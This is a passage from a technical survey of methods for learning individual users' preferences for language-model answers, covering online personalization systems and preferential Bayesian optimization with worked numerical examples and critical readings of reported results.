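*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict weights from the prompt alone. The network learns from prompts paired with answers that people preferred. Several reward models score each answer, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. For example, at a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network is trained to predict these weights, which are then used to combine the rewards when training the language model.

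The formula for the weights treats a high score for the preferred answer as a sign that a quality was important, and it doesn't use the rejected answer. But the preferred answer may score highly on truthfulness simply because nearly every answer to that prompt is truthful. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this mistake by using the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores.

The predicted weights nevertheless worked well in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the resulting model had a win rate of 63.5% against an older version of GPT-4, compared with 44.2% for a model trained with equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 47.3% and 41.4%. Equal weights were a weak comparison on Arena-Hard, where even ordinary fine-tuning on example answers reached 48.5%. The best alternative there reached 62.0%.

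Liu and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show the advantage of weights that adapt to the prompt. As stated, it gives only lower bounds on the loss for fixed and adaptive weights, which can't show that the loss with adaptive weights is small.

Preference Orchestrator uses many people's preferences to infer what a prompt usually calls for. That can provide a sensible default for a user who hasn't said what they want. But it would give Ana and Ben the same weights, because they asked the same question about their wedding toasts.

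## Updating the estimate during a conversation

AMPLe relies on questions in a separate set-up phase, but many users will never sit through one. They start with a real request, so the assistant has to learn from how they react to its answers. The user then has to read every answer that the assistant shows in order to learn. With longer use, the user's wishes may also change after the assistant has learned them.

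### A tutor that learns while it teaches

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces TutorDuel, a benchmark with simulated students, and CODuel, a method for serving them. Each student asks 24 questions in one session and never returns. The tutor can answer in six styles: rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, analogies, a short cheat sheet or step-by-step coaching. For each question, the system picks two styles, shows the student both answers and records which one they choose. It starts with no data about any student and serves 350 of them, one after another.

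CODuel assumes that a student's utility for style p on question q is a weighted sum,

f(p, q) = θ·φ(p, q),

and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The list φ has seven entries. Six of them mark which style it is, and the seventh is another AI model's score for how well that style suits the question. The hidden vector θ therefore contains the student's general liking for each style and a weight on suitability. These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. The system can compute φ before any answer exists, so it generates only the two answers that it shows.

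The estimate for each new student starts from a prior fitted to earlier students' choices. The prior is a mixture of normal distributions that describe recurring kinds of student, plus a broad one, centred on zero, for students unlike any before. After n students, the broad distribution keeps at least 20/(20 + n) of the probability, which is half after 20 students and a tenth after 180.

After every choice, CODuel updates the estimate of θ within each component by Bayesian logistic regression. It then updates the components' shares:

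new share ∝ share in the prior × probability that the component gives to the student's choices so far.

This is the same calculation as for the stranger who might have been Ana, Ben or Carla, but with kinds of student in place of single weight vectors. Once a few choices point to one kind, CODuel can also use the other choices of such students to predict how much this student will like styles they haven't seen.

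Data from earlier students can also mislead the system about a new one. CODuel therefore uses the shared prior only while that prior predicts past students' choices better than a learner that treats each student separately. In a simulation where students had nothing in common, avoidable regret without this check was about 13% higher than when learning each student separately.

### What the wrong answers cost

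Puech and colleagues measure the cost of a question by *strong regret*, which counts both answers shown:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown).

Here U is the student's utility, rescaled so that the best answer to each question scores 1. Suppose the next best answer scores 0.9 and a third scores 0.6. Showing the top two gives a regret of 0.1, while showing the best and the third gives 0.4. Because the system must show two different styles, its regret would be 0.1 even if it knew the student perfectly. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the rest excess regret. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduces excess regret compared with showing random pairs, for three groups of new students asking about new topics.

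| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 mixes of traits | 350 mixes with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CODuel without data from other students | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Linear oracle for each student, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

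The linear oracle uses the same kind of weighted sum as CODuel, but picks each student's weights with full knowledge of their utilities. CODuel achieves 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. Knowing each student's best pair of styles would close most of the gap, so the shortfall probably comes more from having too little information about the student than from misjudging individual questions. The students' choices are also noisy, as two replies from the same simulated student to the same pair agree only about 70% of the time.

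Data from earlier students helped more as they accumulated. Among the eight new profiles, excess regret per student averaged 3.90 for the first quarter of arrivals and 3.19 for the last, while the version without other students' data stayed at about 4.6. But sharing data can also hurt. A competing method pulls every student towards one average, which describes neither a student who loves proofs nor one who hates them. It scored 23 on these profiles, less than learning each student from scratch.

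A language model played the students, and its choices also determined the utilities used for scoring. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons themselves. The model agreed with one 74% of the time and the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. When a different model played the students, CODuel still came first, with scores of 59, 55 and 53. These checks make the ranking of methods fairly credible, but provide little evidence about real students, who may also prefer a style that teaches them less.

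### The best answer now or a more useful comparison

A system that always shows the two answers it expects the student to like most may learn slowly. Suppose Nadia is equally likely to be one of two kinds of student. One kind values proofs at 0.8 and analogies at 0.2, and the other does the reverse. Both value coaching at 0.7 and worked examples at 0.65.

Proofs and analogies are each worth 0.5 to Nadia on average, so the safest pair is coaching and worked examples, with a regret of 1.6 − 1.35 = 0.25. But both kinds of student would choose between these two in the same way, so the system can't infer her kind from her reply. Showing a proof and an analogy instead has a regret of 0.6, because she is sure to dislike one of them. If she reliably picks the one she prefers, her choice identifies her kind, and the system can then pair her favourite style with coaching, for a regret of 0.1. The test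 adds 0.35 to the regret once and reduces it by 0.15 on each later question, so it is worthwhile if at least three questions follow.

CODuel does this calculation for every possible pair and chooses the one with the lowest value of

expected regret now + h × expected regret per question after the reply,

where h is the number of questions left. It doesn't know the future questions, so it averages over 16 recent ones.

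Looking ahead made little difference. Always showing the two styles with the lowest expected regret raised excess regret by 3.9% on the eight new profiles, lowered it by 1.4% on the mixes of traits and had no clear effect on the mixes with quirks. This is likely because the system must compare two different styles every time, so it keeps learning even without looking ahead.

Thompson sampling explores more boldly. It draws one kind of student at random from the current probabilities and shows the pair of answers that suits that kind. On the students used to develop CODuel, this raised excess regret by 22%, because the student sees two poor answers whenever the guess is wrong. For sessions of this length, serving the student well and learning about them conflict less than Nadia's case suggests.

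An assistant's replies can also change the person it is learning about. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models this effect in counselling conversations, and its method chooses replies that balance learning about the user against helping them.

### When the wish itself changes

CODuel treats a student's weights as fixed, which is reasonable for 24 questions but not for an assistant that someone uses for years. Suppose Omar's weight on brevity is 0.2 during his first 50 conversations. He then starts a busy job, and it jumps to 0.8. Each conversation gives the system one reading of the weight, which is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The system updates its estimate by

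new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest reading.

If all readings have equal influence on the estimate, the weight a on the newest reading is 1/51 for the 51st reading and keeps shrinking. If a is constant, the older a reading is, the less it influences the estimate. The table compares four choices of a.

| Influence of the latest reading (a) | Typical error before the change | Average estimate 10 conversations after the change | Conversations until the average is within 0.1 of the new weight |
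|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all readings | 0.03 | 0.30 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 1 |

Giving every reading equal influence is the most accurate method while Omar's wishes stay the same, but the estimate needs 250 conversations to adjust when they change. With a = 0.5 it adjusts in three, but it also responds strongly to one-off circumstances. If Omar is in a hurry one afternoon and the reading comes out at 0.8, the estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. With a = 0.1 it would move to 0.26, and with equal influence to 0.21.

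A hurried afternoon and the first day of a new job can produce the same reading, but the first change is temporary and the second may last, so no constant a is right for both. An ordinary posterior over fixed weights adapts slowly when the user's weights change, as does the estimator that never discounts old replies. If 50 replies have each doubled the odds of one weight vector over another, it takes 50 equally strong replies in the other direction to restore the original odds.

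### Two speeds of forgetting

One remedy is to keep a slow estimate and a fast one. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, do this in VARS (Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring). VARS turns a user's remarks into notes, such as "when coding, include type hints". General notes always go into the prompt. Of those that apply only in certain situations, VARS adds the three with the highest scores:

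score = relevance to the request + (2 z_long + 5 z_short)·v.

Here v is a list of 256 numbers that represents the note's content, and z_long and z_short are the user's long-term and short-term vectors. The user's next message then provides a reward r between −1 and 1, based mainly on keywords such as "thanks" or "redo". VARS computes

push = g × (r − b) × (v_used − v_expected)

and updates the vectors by

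z_long ← z_long + 0.01 × push,

z_short ← 0.9 × z_short + 0.05 × push.

The number b is the user's running average reward, and g is a rough guess at how much the choice of notes contributed to the result. The last factor is the average of the notes used minus the average of all the candidates, with each candidate weighted by how likely VARS was to choose it. So if a turn goes better than usual, notes like the ones it used score higher next time.

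With these settings, a push initially changes scores 12.5 times as much through the short-term vector as through the long-term one. The short-term vector then shrinks by 10% per turn and resets to zero when the session ends, while the long-term vector does not decay. After Omar changes jobs, VARS could adjust within a conversation, but it would have to adjust again in each new conversation until new pushes had outweighed the old ones in the long-term vector.

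Hao and colleagues tested VARS with 60 simulated users, who each had 60 sessions of maths or coding. VARS solved 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.4% for an assistant that wrote itself a summary after each session and 54.3% for one with no memory. The difference between VARS and the summary-writing assistant could easily be chance. There is better evidence that VARS saved effort. With VARS, 26.4% of sessions ran out of turns and users wrote 194 tokens per session, compared with 28.8% and 208 tokens with the summary-writing assistant.

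The same system without user vectors solved 52.0% of the tasks and ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement in success to the vectors, but the vectors seem too small to explain it. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of 0.0033. If the notes' vectors have a length of about 1, as is usual for text embeddings, a long-term vector of that length changes a note's score by at most 0.007. Relevance is the logarithm of a probability, so this is like raising that probability by at most 0.7%, which could decide only near-ties. Each update to the short-term vector has more influence, but that vector starts from zero in every session.

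A smaller test with a stronger model removed the vectors separately. Success was 74.0% with both, 72.7% with only the short-term vector, 71.3% with only the long-term vector and 70.0% with neither. Each figure comes from 150 sessions, so the highest and lowest differ by six sessions. Users' preferences stayed the same throughout both tests, so neither could show how VARS follows a lasting change.

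### Competing descriptions of the user

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, keep several explanations of a user's choices at once. HyperTrace maintains five written hypotheses, such as "prefers concise implementation details", each with a weight. When the user chooses an answer, a language model scores all the candidate answers as if each hypothesis were true. The Bradley–Terry model turns these scores into probabilities, and

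new weight of a hypothesis ∝ old weight × probability that it gave to the user's choice.

Suppose Petra chooses a short piece of code over a long tutorial. If she wants concise code, the code scores 4 and the tutorial 2, so the probability of her choice is 88%. If she wants every step explained, the code scores 2 and the tutorial 3, so the probability of her choice is 27%. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before her choice, their probabilities are now 77% and 23%.

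CODuel updates its kinds of student in the same way. The weights here represent how believable each description is, so they aren't trade-off weights. HyperTrace can also rewrite or replace a hypothesis that no longer fits, so it avoids the slowness to change of an ordinary posterior. If the hypotheses become too similar, it merges them and writes new ones about other aspects of the answers.

At the end of a session, HyperTrace updates its long-term memory by

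new memory weight = (1 − α) × old memory weight + α × weight at the end of the session,

where α = (1 − e^(−T)) × √(1 − H). T is the number of turns that gave evidence, and H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal weights. This is the same rule as for Omar, except that a now depends on the evidence. If the session ends with equal weights, α is zero and the memory doesn't change. If five turns leave one hypothesis with 80% and the others with 5% each, α is 0.71, and a hypothesis with a weight of 0.2 in memory rises to 0.63.

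A single decisive session can therefore largely overwrite an old weight. HyperTrace limits the damage from this fast forgetting by labelling hypotheses with topics. At the start of a session, it retrieves the five that best match the user's first message, so a user's impatience while coding need not affect advice about cooking.

The main test replayed the real choices of 50 participants in PRISM. After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. That alternative was a list of up to ten points about the user, which a language model revised after every choice. At most about 200 choices came after the twentieth turn, so each percentage has a margin of error of around seven points. HyperTrace had a similar lead (37.7% to 30.4%) on PersonaMem-v2, a dataset of simulated users, which makes it more likely that the difference is real.

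A cheaper version of HyperTrace also lost little accuracy when feedback was missing. When Shen, Mao and colleagues withheld 80% of the choices, its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 55.7%. The full version costs about 2.8 cents per turn, and the cheaper one 1.3 cents.

A language model first decides whether each turn contains information about the user's preferences. It skipped 49% of the turns in PRISM, including greetings. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 50.5%, a larger drop than removing the long-term memory caused. The step seems to have mattered more than any other part of the design.

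### Deciding which turns may change the profile

CORE makes that decision separately for each part of the user's profile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, divide the profile into settings such as explanation style, budget and length. Each setting has a probability for each of its possible values, including "unknown". At every turn, a trained model scores how strongly the user's message supports each value. From these scores it calculates whether the message is relevant, whether it is ambiguous and whether it conflicts with the profile. It then chooses one of three actions for each setting:

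- *commit*, if the evidence is clear enough to change the profile
- *defer*, if the evidence might reflect a lasting preference but is still unclear
- *ignore*, if the message is irrelevant or concerns only the current task

The update is

new probability of a value ∝ old probability × exp(g × evidence for the value).

The strength g is between 0 and 1 when CORE commits, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Omar's profile gives "brief" 80% and "detailed" 20%, and he asks for all the details just this once. If the evidence favours "detailed" by 2 points, updating with g = 1 would raise it to 65%, so one remark would reverse the profile. Updating with g = 0.5 would raise it to 40%. CORE should give him the details now but set g = 0, which leaves "detailed" at 20%.

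Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that a system with g fixed at 1 gradually loses correct preferences, because each misleading remark lowers their log-odds. If "brief" starts at 80% and each misleading remark lowers its log-odds by 0.3, five of them are enough to make "detailed" more likely. But their bound leaves out remarks that support the true preference, and enough of those would prevent the loss.

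Their benchmark, PERSIST, tests this with conversations that first establish a preference, then add vague hints and finally pressure the assistant, for example through false urgency or appeals to authority. CORE followed the established preference in 80.8% of cases and resisted unsupported pressure in 76.4%. The figures for RLPA, an agent trained to build a profile of the user, were 71.9% and 66.1%. On ALOE, where users reveal their preferences gradually, a language-model judge gave CORE an alignment score of 82.9% and RLPA 75.8%. Without the three actions, CORE's score fell to 78.8%. Human evaluators preferred CORE in 62 of 96 paired conversations and RLPA in 22, with 12 ties.

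A system that never updated its estimate could also do well under pressure, so Zhang and colleagues separately tested CORE with users whose preferences changed. When a user clearly announced a lasting change, CORE updated the profile at once, and the probability of the new value rose from 58% to 74% and then 82% over three turns. When a user was tentative at first and then confirmed the change, CORE deferred the update, and the new value became the most likely after the confirmation. Requests limited to one task left the profile unchanged.

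This is the most direct test of a changed wish among the three designs, but it covers only a few turns and only changes the user stated. Someone whose tastes shift gradually may never say so. CORE keeps no separate record of deferred evidence, so weak hints in different conversations may never add up to an update. It also needs an established preference to judge conflicts against. When the pressure came before the user had expressed any preference, CORE wrongly updated the profile in 20.9% of cases, compared with 11.6% when it came afterwards.

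### From profiles back to trade-off weights

Of these systems, only CODuel ranks answers by a weighted sum and estimates the weights. VARS keeps a numeric vector, but uses it to choose notes. HyperTrace replaces the trade-off vector with weighted descriptions, and CORE with probabilities for named settings. Descriptions can express conditions that a fixed weight vector can't, such as "brief when debugging, detailed when learning something new". But a model conditioned on weights can't use descriptions directly, so it would need a translator like the one in the navigation robot.

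CORE's way of limiting updates would also work for numeric weights. If the evidence is the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, CORE's formula updates a posterior over weight vectors, and g = 1 gives the ordinary update. In the example of the stranger who preferred A to B, the ordinary update gave the weights of Ana, Ben and Carla probabilities of 62%, 29% and 9%. With g = 0.5, the probabilities would be 48%, 33% and 18%, and with g = 0 they would remain equal. Choosing g would be the difficult part, because a click on one of two answers rarely shows whether the person will want the same thing tomorrow.

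## Preferential Bayesian optimization: finding the point without assuming a weighted sum

No weighted sum ranks the balanced toast, C, above both the dry plan, A, and the string of jokes, B, as Dana does. *Preferential Bayesian optimization* can still learn this preference, because its usual form assumes only that answers with similar scores are worth about the same to the user.

### A distribution over utility functions

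The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For every combination of scores y, it gives a normal distribution for the user's utility g(y). The mean is the current best guess, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the utilities of two combinations, which is usually close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for very different ones. A reply about one answer therefore also gives information about similar answers.

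The user's choices update this distribution through a *probit* likelihood:

P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and λ is the noise level. Φ has nearly the same shape as the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model, and some systems use the sigmoid instead. The exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so systems approximate it with one.

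Chu and Ghahramani introduced this combination in 2005, but they learned from fixed sets of comparisons. From 2007, Brochu and colleagues had the system choose new comparisons as it learned. The user compares the best option so far with the new option that has the highest *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which an option might beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero.

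### Choosing the next pair

A formula for choosing what to ask or try next is called an acquisition function. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, propose asking about the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO), which is the average of whichever utility is higher:

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = μ₂ + Δ Φ(Δ/σ) + σ φ(Δ/σ).

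Here μ₂ is the mean utility of the second option, Δ is the first option's mean minus the second's, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities, and φ is the standard normal density. A pair scores highly if both options look good and it's unclear which is better.

Suppose the system has no information about Dana's preferences at first, so every answer has a mean utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The kernel is exp(−squared distance between the scores), which gives a correlation of 0.59 between A and C, 0.59 between B and C, and 0.14 between A and B. The noise level is 0.2. Dana first compares A with C and picks C.

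| Answer | Helpfulness and humour | Mean utility after the first reply | Mean utility after the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.34 | 0.05 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.34 | 0.71 |

After this reply, B has a slightly higher mean than C, although Dana hasn't judged B yet. Her choice suggests that utility rises with distance from A, and B is further from A than C is. For the pair B and C, Δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.90, so EUBO is 0.34 + 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.72. EUBO is 0.55 for A and B and 0.38 for A and C. The system therefore asks about B and C, and Dana picks C again. C now has by far the highest mean, so the system recommends it. From the same two choices, the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum inferred equal weights, which led to an answer she had rejected.

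Lin and colleagues prove that if replies contain no errors, the pair with the highest EUBO is the most useful question to ask before making a recommendation. With noisy replies, the resulting recommendation is worth at most 0.43λ less on average than one based on the best error-free question. For Nadia, who loves either proofs or analogies and dislikes the other, EUBO picks a proof and an analogy, because one of them is certain to be worth 0.8. The rule that CODuel uses for its simulated students also counts how bad the worse answer is, which matters if she has to read both while she works. EUBO is better suited to a set-up phase in which only the final recommendation counts.

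Expected improvement is a less reliable rule for choosing both options. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *qEUBO* that it can stop learning once the system has a good option whose utility it knows precisely. Showing that option again has no expected improvement, so the rule leaves it out and compares unfamiliar options only with each other. The system then never learns whether any of them is better than the good option. They tested EUBO and several other rules on six simulated problems with four to seven dimensions. Each run started with four random questions per dimension, followed by 150 chosen by the rule being tested. EUBO came closest to the best option on five of the six problems. Letting the user pick from four options instead of two reduced the number of questions needed.

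### Using the knowledge that more is better

After Dana's two replies, the system would underrate a fourth answer that scored (0.9, 0.9). This answer is much better than C on both qualities, but its predicted mean utility is only 0.29. This is because the model has no built-in assumption that higher scores are better, and its predicted mean falls back towards 0 for answers far from the ones Dana has judged.

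Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, correct this in two ways for users who want as much as possible of every quality. They start the Gaussian process from an equally weighted sum instead of zero. They also add virtual comparisons, hidden from the user, in which each option beats an imaginary one with the worst score on every dimension and loses to an imaginary one with the best. In simulations with five objectives, both changes helped the system find better options sooner. But keeping the weighted sum eventually hindered the search, so they removed it after five questions. A weighted sum can therefore be a good first guess even when the user's utility isn't a weighted sum.

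Zintgraf and colleagues used the method to choose among policies that a multi-objective planner had already produced. They also compared pairwise questions with a ranking that the user extends one option at a time. Ranking did better in simulations because it shows how each option relates to all the others. Fifty people then chose between job offers for a persona described to them, with one minute for each type of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions, and reached similar utility with both. Most preferred ranking, although more of them felt that the pairwise system understood them.

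Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also used the tool to choose signal settings for a busy area. The settings differed on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different road users. Of the 256 settings, 75 remained after removing those that another setting beat on every objective. The experts stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, and after 8 and 12 ranking questions. They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different ones when answering pairwise questions. The type of question therefore changed the final choice of at least one expert, which suggests that about 20 comparisons were too few or that the expert's judgments weren't stable.

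### When each candidate is costly to try

In these examples, the system already had every option's scores. Sometimes it has to build and test a candidate to get its scores. For example, a new mixture of specialist models has to answer many test prompts before anyone knows how helpful and funny it is. In such cases, a second Gaussian process can predict a candidate's scores f(x) from its settings x, and its utility is g(f(x)).

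*Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) uses the example of a patient choosing a cancer treatment, where a slow simulator calculates each treatment's benefits, side effects and cost. The method chooses which treatment to simulate by its expected improvement, averaged over the patient's plausible utility functions and the uncertain scores. Earlier systems estimated the utility function first, then searched as if the estimate were exact. At the end, the patient picks from a menu of the best treatments found, so the system never has to settle on one estimate of their utility. The experiments used utility functions with a fixed formula and a few unknown numbers, because searching with samples from a more flexible model can be slow.

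Lin and colleagues use Gaussian processes to model both the scores and the utility. Their system can ask about hypothetical results, so the user doesn't have to wait for each test. Asking about every imaginable combination of scores would waste questions on results that no candidate can produce, so the system draws one plausible version of the score model and asks only about results attainable under that version.

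They tested this on simulated design problems with three to nine outcomes and several kinds of utility function, including one with a single ideal target. The simulated users answered 75 comparison questions and made mistakes 10% of the time. The system found better designs than methods that ignored preferences or modelled utility directly from the settings. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of tests worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds. In pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, each question took between 8 and 13 seconds on average, so 75 would take about 10 to 16 minutes.

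### Asking what should improve

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) adds a second kind of question, the *improvement request*, in which the user looks at one result and names the objective that most needs to improve. With ten objectives, the answer can provide up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a pairwise comparison.

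Their main version assumes a Chebyshev utility:

U(y) = min(y₁/w₁, …, y_L/w_L),

where the L weights are positive and sum to one. The utility depends only on the objective that lags furthest behind its weight. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for humour, the user wants scores in the ratio 6 to 4, and extra helpfulness beyond that is worth nothing until humour catches up. This utility has no more unknown numbers than a weighted sum, but it can put C first. At equal weights, C is worth 0.8 to Dana, and A and B are worth 0.

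The formula can't describe someone who would choose A, because a score of 0 on humour makes the whole utility 0 whatever the weights. Ozaki and colleagues offer a variant that measures scores from an adjustable reference point, which solves the problem if that point is low enough. They estimate the reference point only from comparisons, arguing that it disappears from the slopes of the utility function. But it also affects which objective lags behind, so improvement requests should provide some information about it.

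The system treats an improvement request as information about those slopes. If the user names humour, utility should rise faster with humour than with any other score. Suppose an answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.3 for humour, and the user asks for more humour. Under the Chebyshev utility, humour lags behind only if 0.3 divided by its weight is less than 0.6 divided by helpfulness's weight, so the weight on humour must be above one third. If the user asked for more helpfulness instead, it would be below one third. With a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights and never change, so a user would name the same objective for every answer.

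To choose questions, the system uses information gain, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues do for robots. To choose the next candidate to test, it maximizes

expected improvement(x) = average of max(U(f(x)) − U_best, 0),

where the average covers both the uncertain scores and the uncertain weights, and U_best is the utility of the best result so far. Suppose the best result so far scores (0.5, 0.5), and the user's weights are equally likely to be (0.5, 0.5) or (0.7, 0.3). A candidate with expected scores of (0.8, 0.3) would be worse for the first set of weights, but better by 0.29 for the second. If those scores are certain, its expected improvement is 0.14. A system that used only the average weights, (0.6, 0.4), would see no improvement and might never try it.

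### How well the requests worked

Ozaki and colleagues first measured how quickly the system learned the weights. Each round included one comparison and one improvement request. With ten objectives, weights drawn from the posterior were about 0.1 from the true weights after a few tens of rounds. A random guess from the distribution that produced the true weights would typically be about 0.29 away, so the replies removed roughly two thirds of the error. Choosing the questions by information gain clearly helped.

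They then measured regret, here the difference in utility between the best possible candidate and the best one tested so far. They tested on seven standard mathematical problems and on tuning classifiers for six datasets. On one dataset, users differed in how much they cared about accuracy on each of ten image classes. Regret fell faster with their method than with random search, a search for the whole front, or the method of Astudillo and Frazier. It fell almost as fast as for a system that knew the true weights from the start, except on the ten-class task, where knowing the weights helped.

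Part of the new system's lead over Astudillo and Frazier's method came from the improvement requests, which that method can't use. With comparisons alone, the new system still did better, but on one problem it did so only after about 25 rounds.

The simulated users suited the system. In most tests they had exactly the Chebyshev utility that it assumed, and they almost never made a mistake in an improvement request. Under this utility, the slope is at least 1 for the lagging objective and 0 for all the others, and the noise that Ozaki and colleagues added was too small to hide that difference. A real person might name the objective they care about most in general, or the one they noticed last.

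In another set of tests, the users had a smoother utility that still rose with every score. A version of the system that modeled the utility with a Gaussian process, and assumed that higher scores are never worse, did better than the Chebyshev version in these tests. Ozaki and colleagues expect the Gaussian process to need more replies than the Chebyshev utility when the Chebyshev formula fits the user, because it has more to learn.

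### PUB-MOBO: moving a preferred candidate to the front

A candidate with a high estimated utility may still lie well short of the front, so that some nearby candidate is better on every objective. PUB-MOBO (Preference-Utility-Balanced Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization) adds a step that looks for such improvements. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, describe three stages that repeat until the system has used up its budget of tests:

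1. The user compares the pair with the highest EUBO.
2. The system tests the candidate with the highest expected improvement, averaged over uncertain scores and utilities.
3. Starting from that candidate, it takes up to ten small steps that should improve every objective at once.

The third stage uses the gradient of each score, which lists how fast the score changes with each setting. The system finds the shortest mixture of these gradients, using non-negative proportions that sum to one. For example, if a model has two settings, the gradients might be (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for humour. Raising the first setting alone would increase helpfulness but reduce humour. The shortest mixture uses equal proportions and gives (0.2, 0.4), and a small step in this direction raises both scores at the same rate. If the shortest mixture has length zero, no small step can improve every score,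 and the search stops. The proportions are calculated only from the gradients and do not depend on what the user values.

PUB-MOBO has to estimate the gradients from its model of the scores, and these estimates can be poor even near candidates it has tested. After every step, it therefore tests the new candidate and one other, selected to make the gradient estimate more certain.

Ip and colleagues tested PUB-MOBO on three synthetic problems with two objectives and three engineering problems with three or four objectives, using 20 random seeds for each. They measured regret as a share of the best attainable utility, and the distance to the front. PUB-MOBO had the lowest regret and came closest to the front on all six problems. The first two stages alone, which follow Lin and colleagues, did much worse. Taking steps without any extra tests hardly helped. Testing only the new candidates helped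 on most of the synthetic problems, but not on the engineering ones.

PUB-MOBO's advantage over the two-stage method is more informative when measured per test than per question. Each PUB-MOBO round includes one question and up to 21 tests, while the two-stage method runs one test per question. The synthetic problems allowed 100 tests, enough for only about five rounds if every local search ran to its limit. PUB-MOBO also did better for the same number of tests, so the local search is useful. The method suits cases where the user has little time for questions and tests are easy to run.

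The local search assumes that users always prefer a result that is better on every objective. Ip and colleagues built this into their simulated users, whose utility rises whenever every objective improves. The assumption is reasonable for safety or factual accuracy, but it may be wrong for humour, because Dana might want one joke and find five annoying. The search would keep adding jokes as long as nothing else got worse. Lin and colleagues' method doesn't assume that more is better, so it can learn a preference for a moderate amount.

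### What flexibility costs

A weighted sum or a Chebyshev utility with d dimensions has only d − 1 unknown numbers. A Gaussian process may have to learn the utility separately in many regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with d. For example, if a user's opinion of one combination of scores reveals little about combinations more than a quarter of the range away, we can divide each dimension into quarters, which gives 16 regions with two dimensions, 64 with three and 4,096 with six. With a good acquisition function, the user doesn't have to answer questions about most of the poor regions, but it still takes some questions to find the good ones.

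The experiments are consistent with this, although they differ too much for a direct comparison. AMPLe converged within 20 to 40 replies when users had linear utilities over four dimensions. Astudillo and colleagues allowed 166 to 178 questions for problems with four to seven dimensions. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) say in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that existing methods struggle beyond a moderate number of dimensions because they search the whole space. Their methods search near the best option found so far, which can greatly reduce total regret over a run when there are many dimensions. However, a local search can miss a very different option that the user would have preferred.

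Knowing that more is better rules out many possible utility functions without asking the user anything. Assuming a formula rules out even more, but these can include the user's true utility function. With only ten or twenty replies and several dimensions, a simple formula will often work better than a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is more worthwhile with two or three dimensions, or when a user's replies keep contradicting the formula, as Dana's did.

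Using even a flexible utility function means assuming that the user can always choose between two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two options are incomparable, for example when one is faster and the other safer. They treat this answer as evidence that the objectives conflict, rather than discarding it as a mistake. But they prove that any model that treats such answers sensibly has a non-convex loss, so fitting it may stop at a poor solution.

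### Few uses with language models so far

As of late 2026, few published examples use preferential Bayesian optimization to choose how to merge, prompt or decode from a language model. In the closest recent work, *LILO* (2025), the user comments on results in ordinary language, and a language model turns the comments into pairwise preferences between those results. A Gaussian process then learns the user's utility from these preferences. One comment can determine many comparisons, and the language model never has to produce a numerical weight.

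One reason for the lack of examples is the computation required. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) points out that the computing time and memory for a Gaussian process grow quickly with the number of dimensions and comparisons, making it less suitable for fine-tuning language models. This is a strong objection to searching over a model's parameters, but a much weaker one for a weight-conditioned model with three weights or a mixture of three specialists, where the search covers only two independent numbers.

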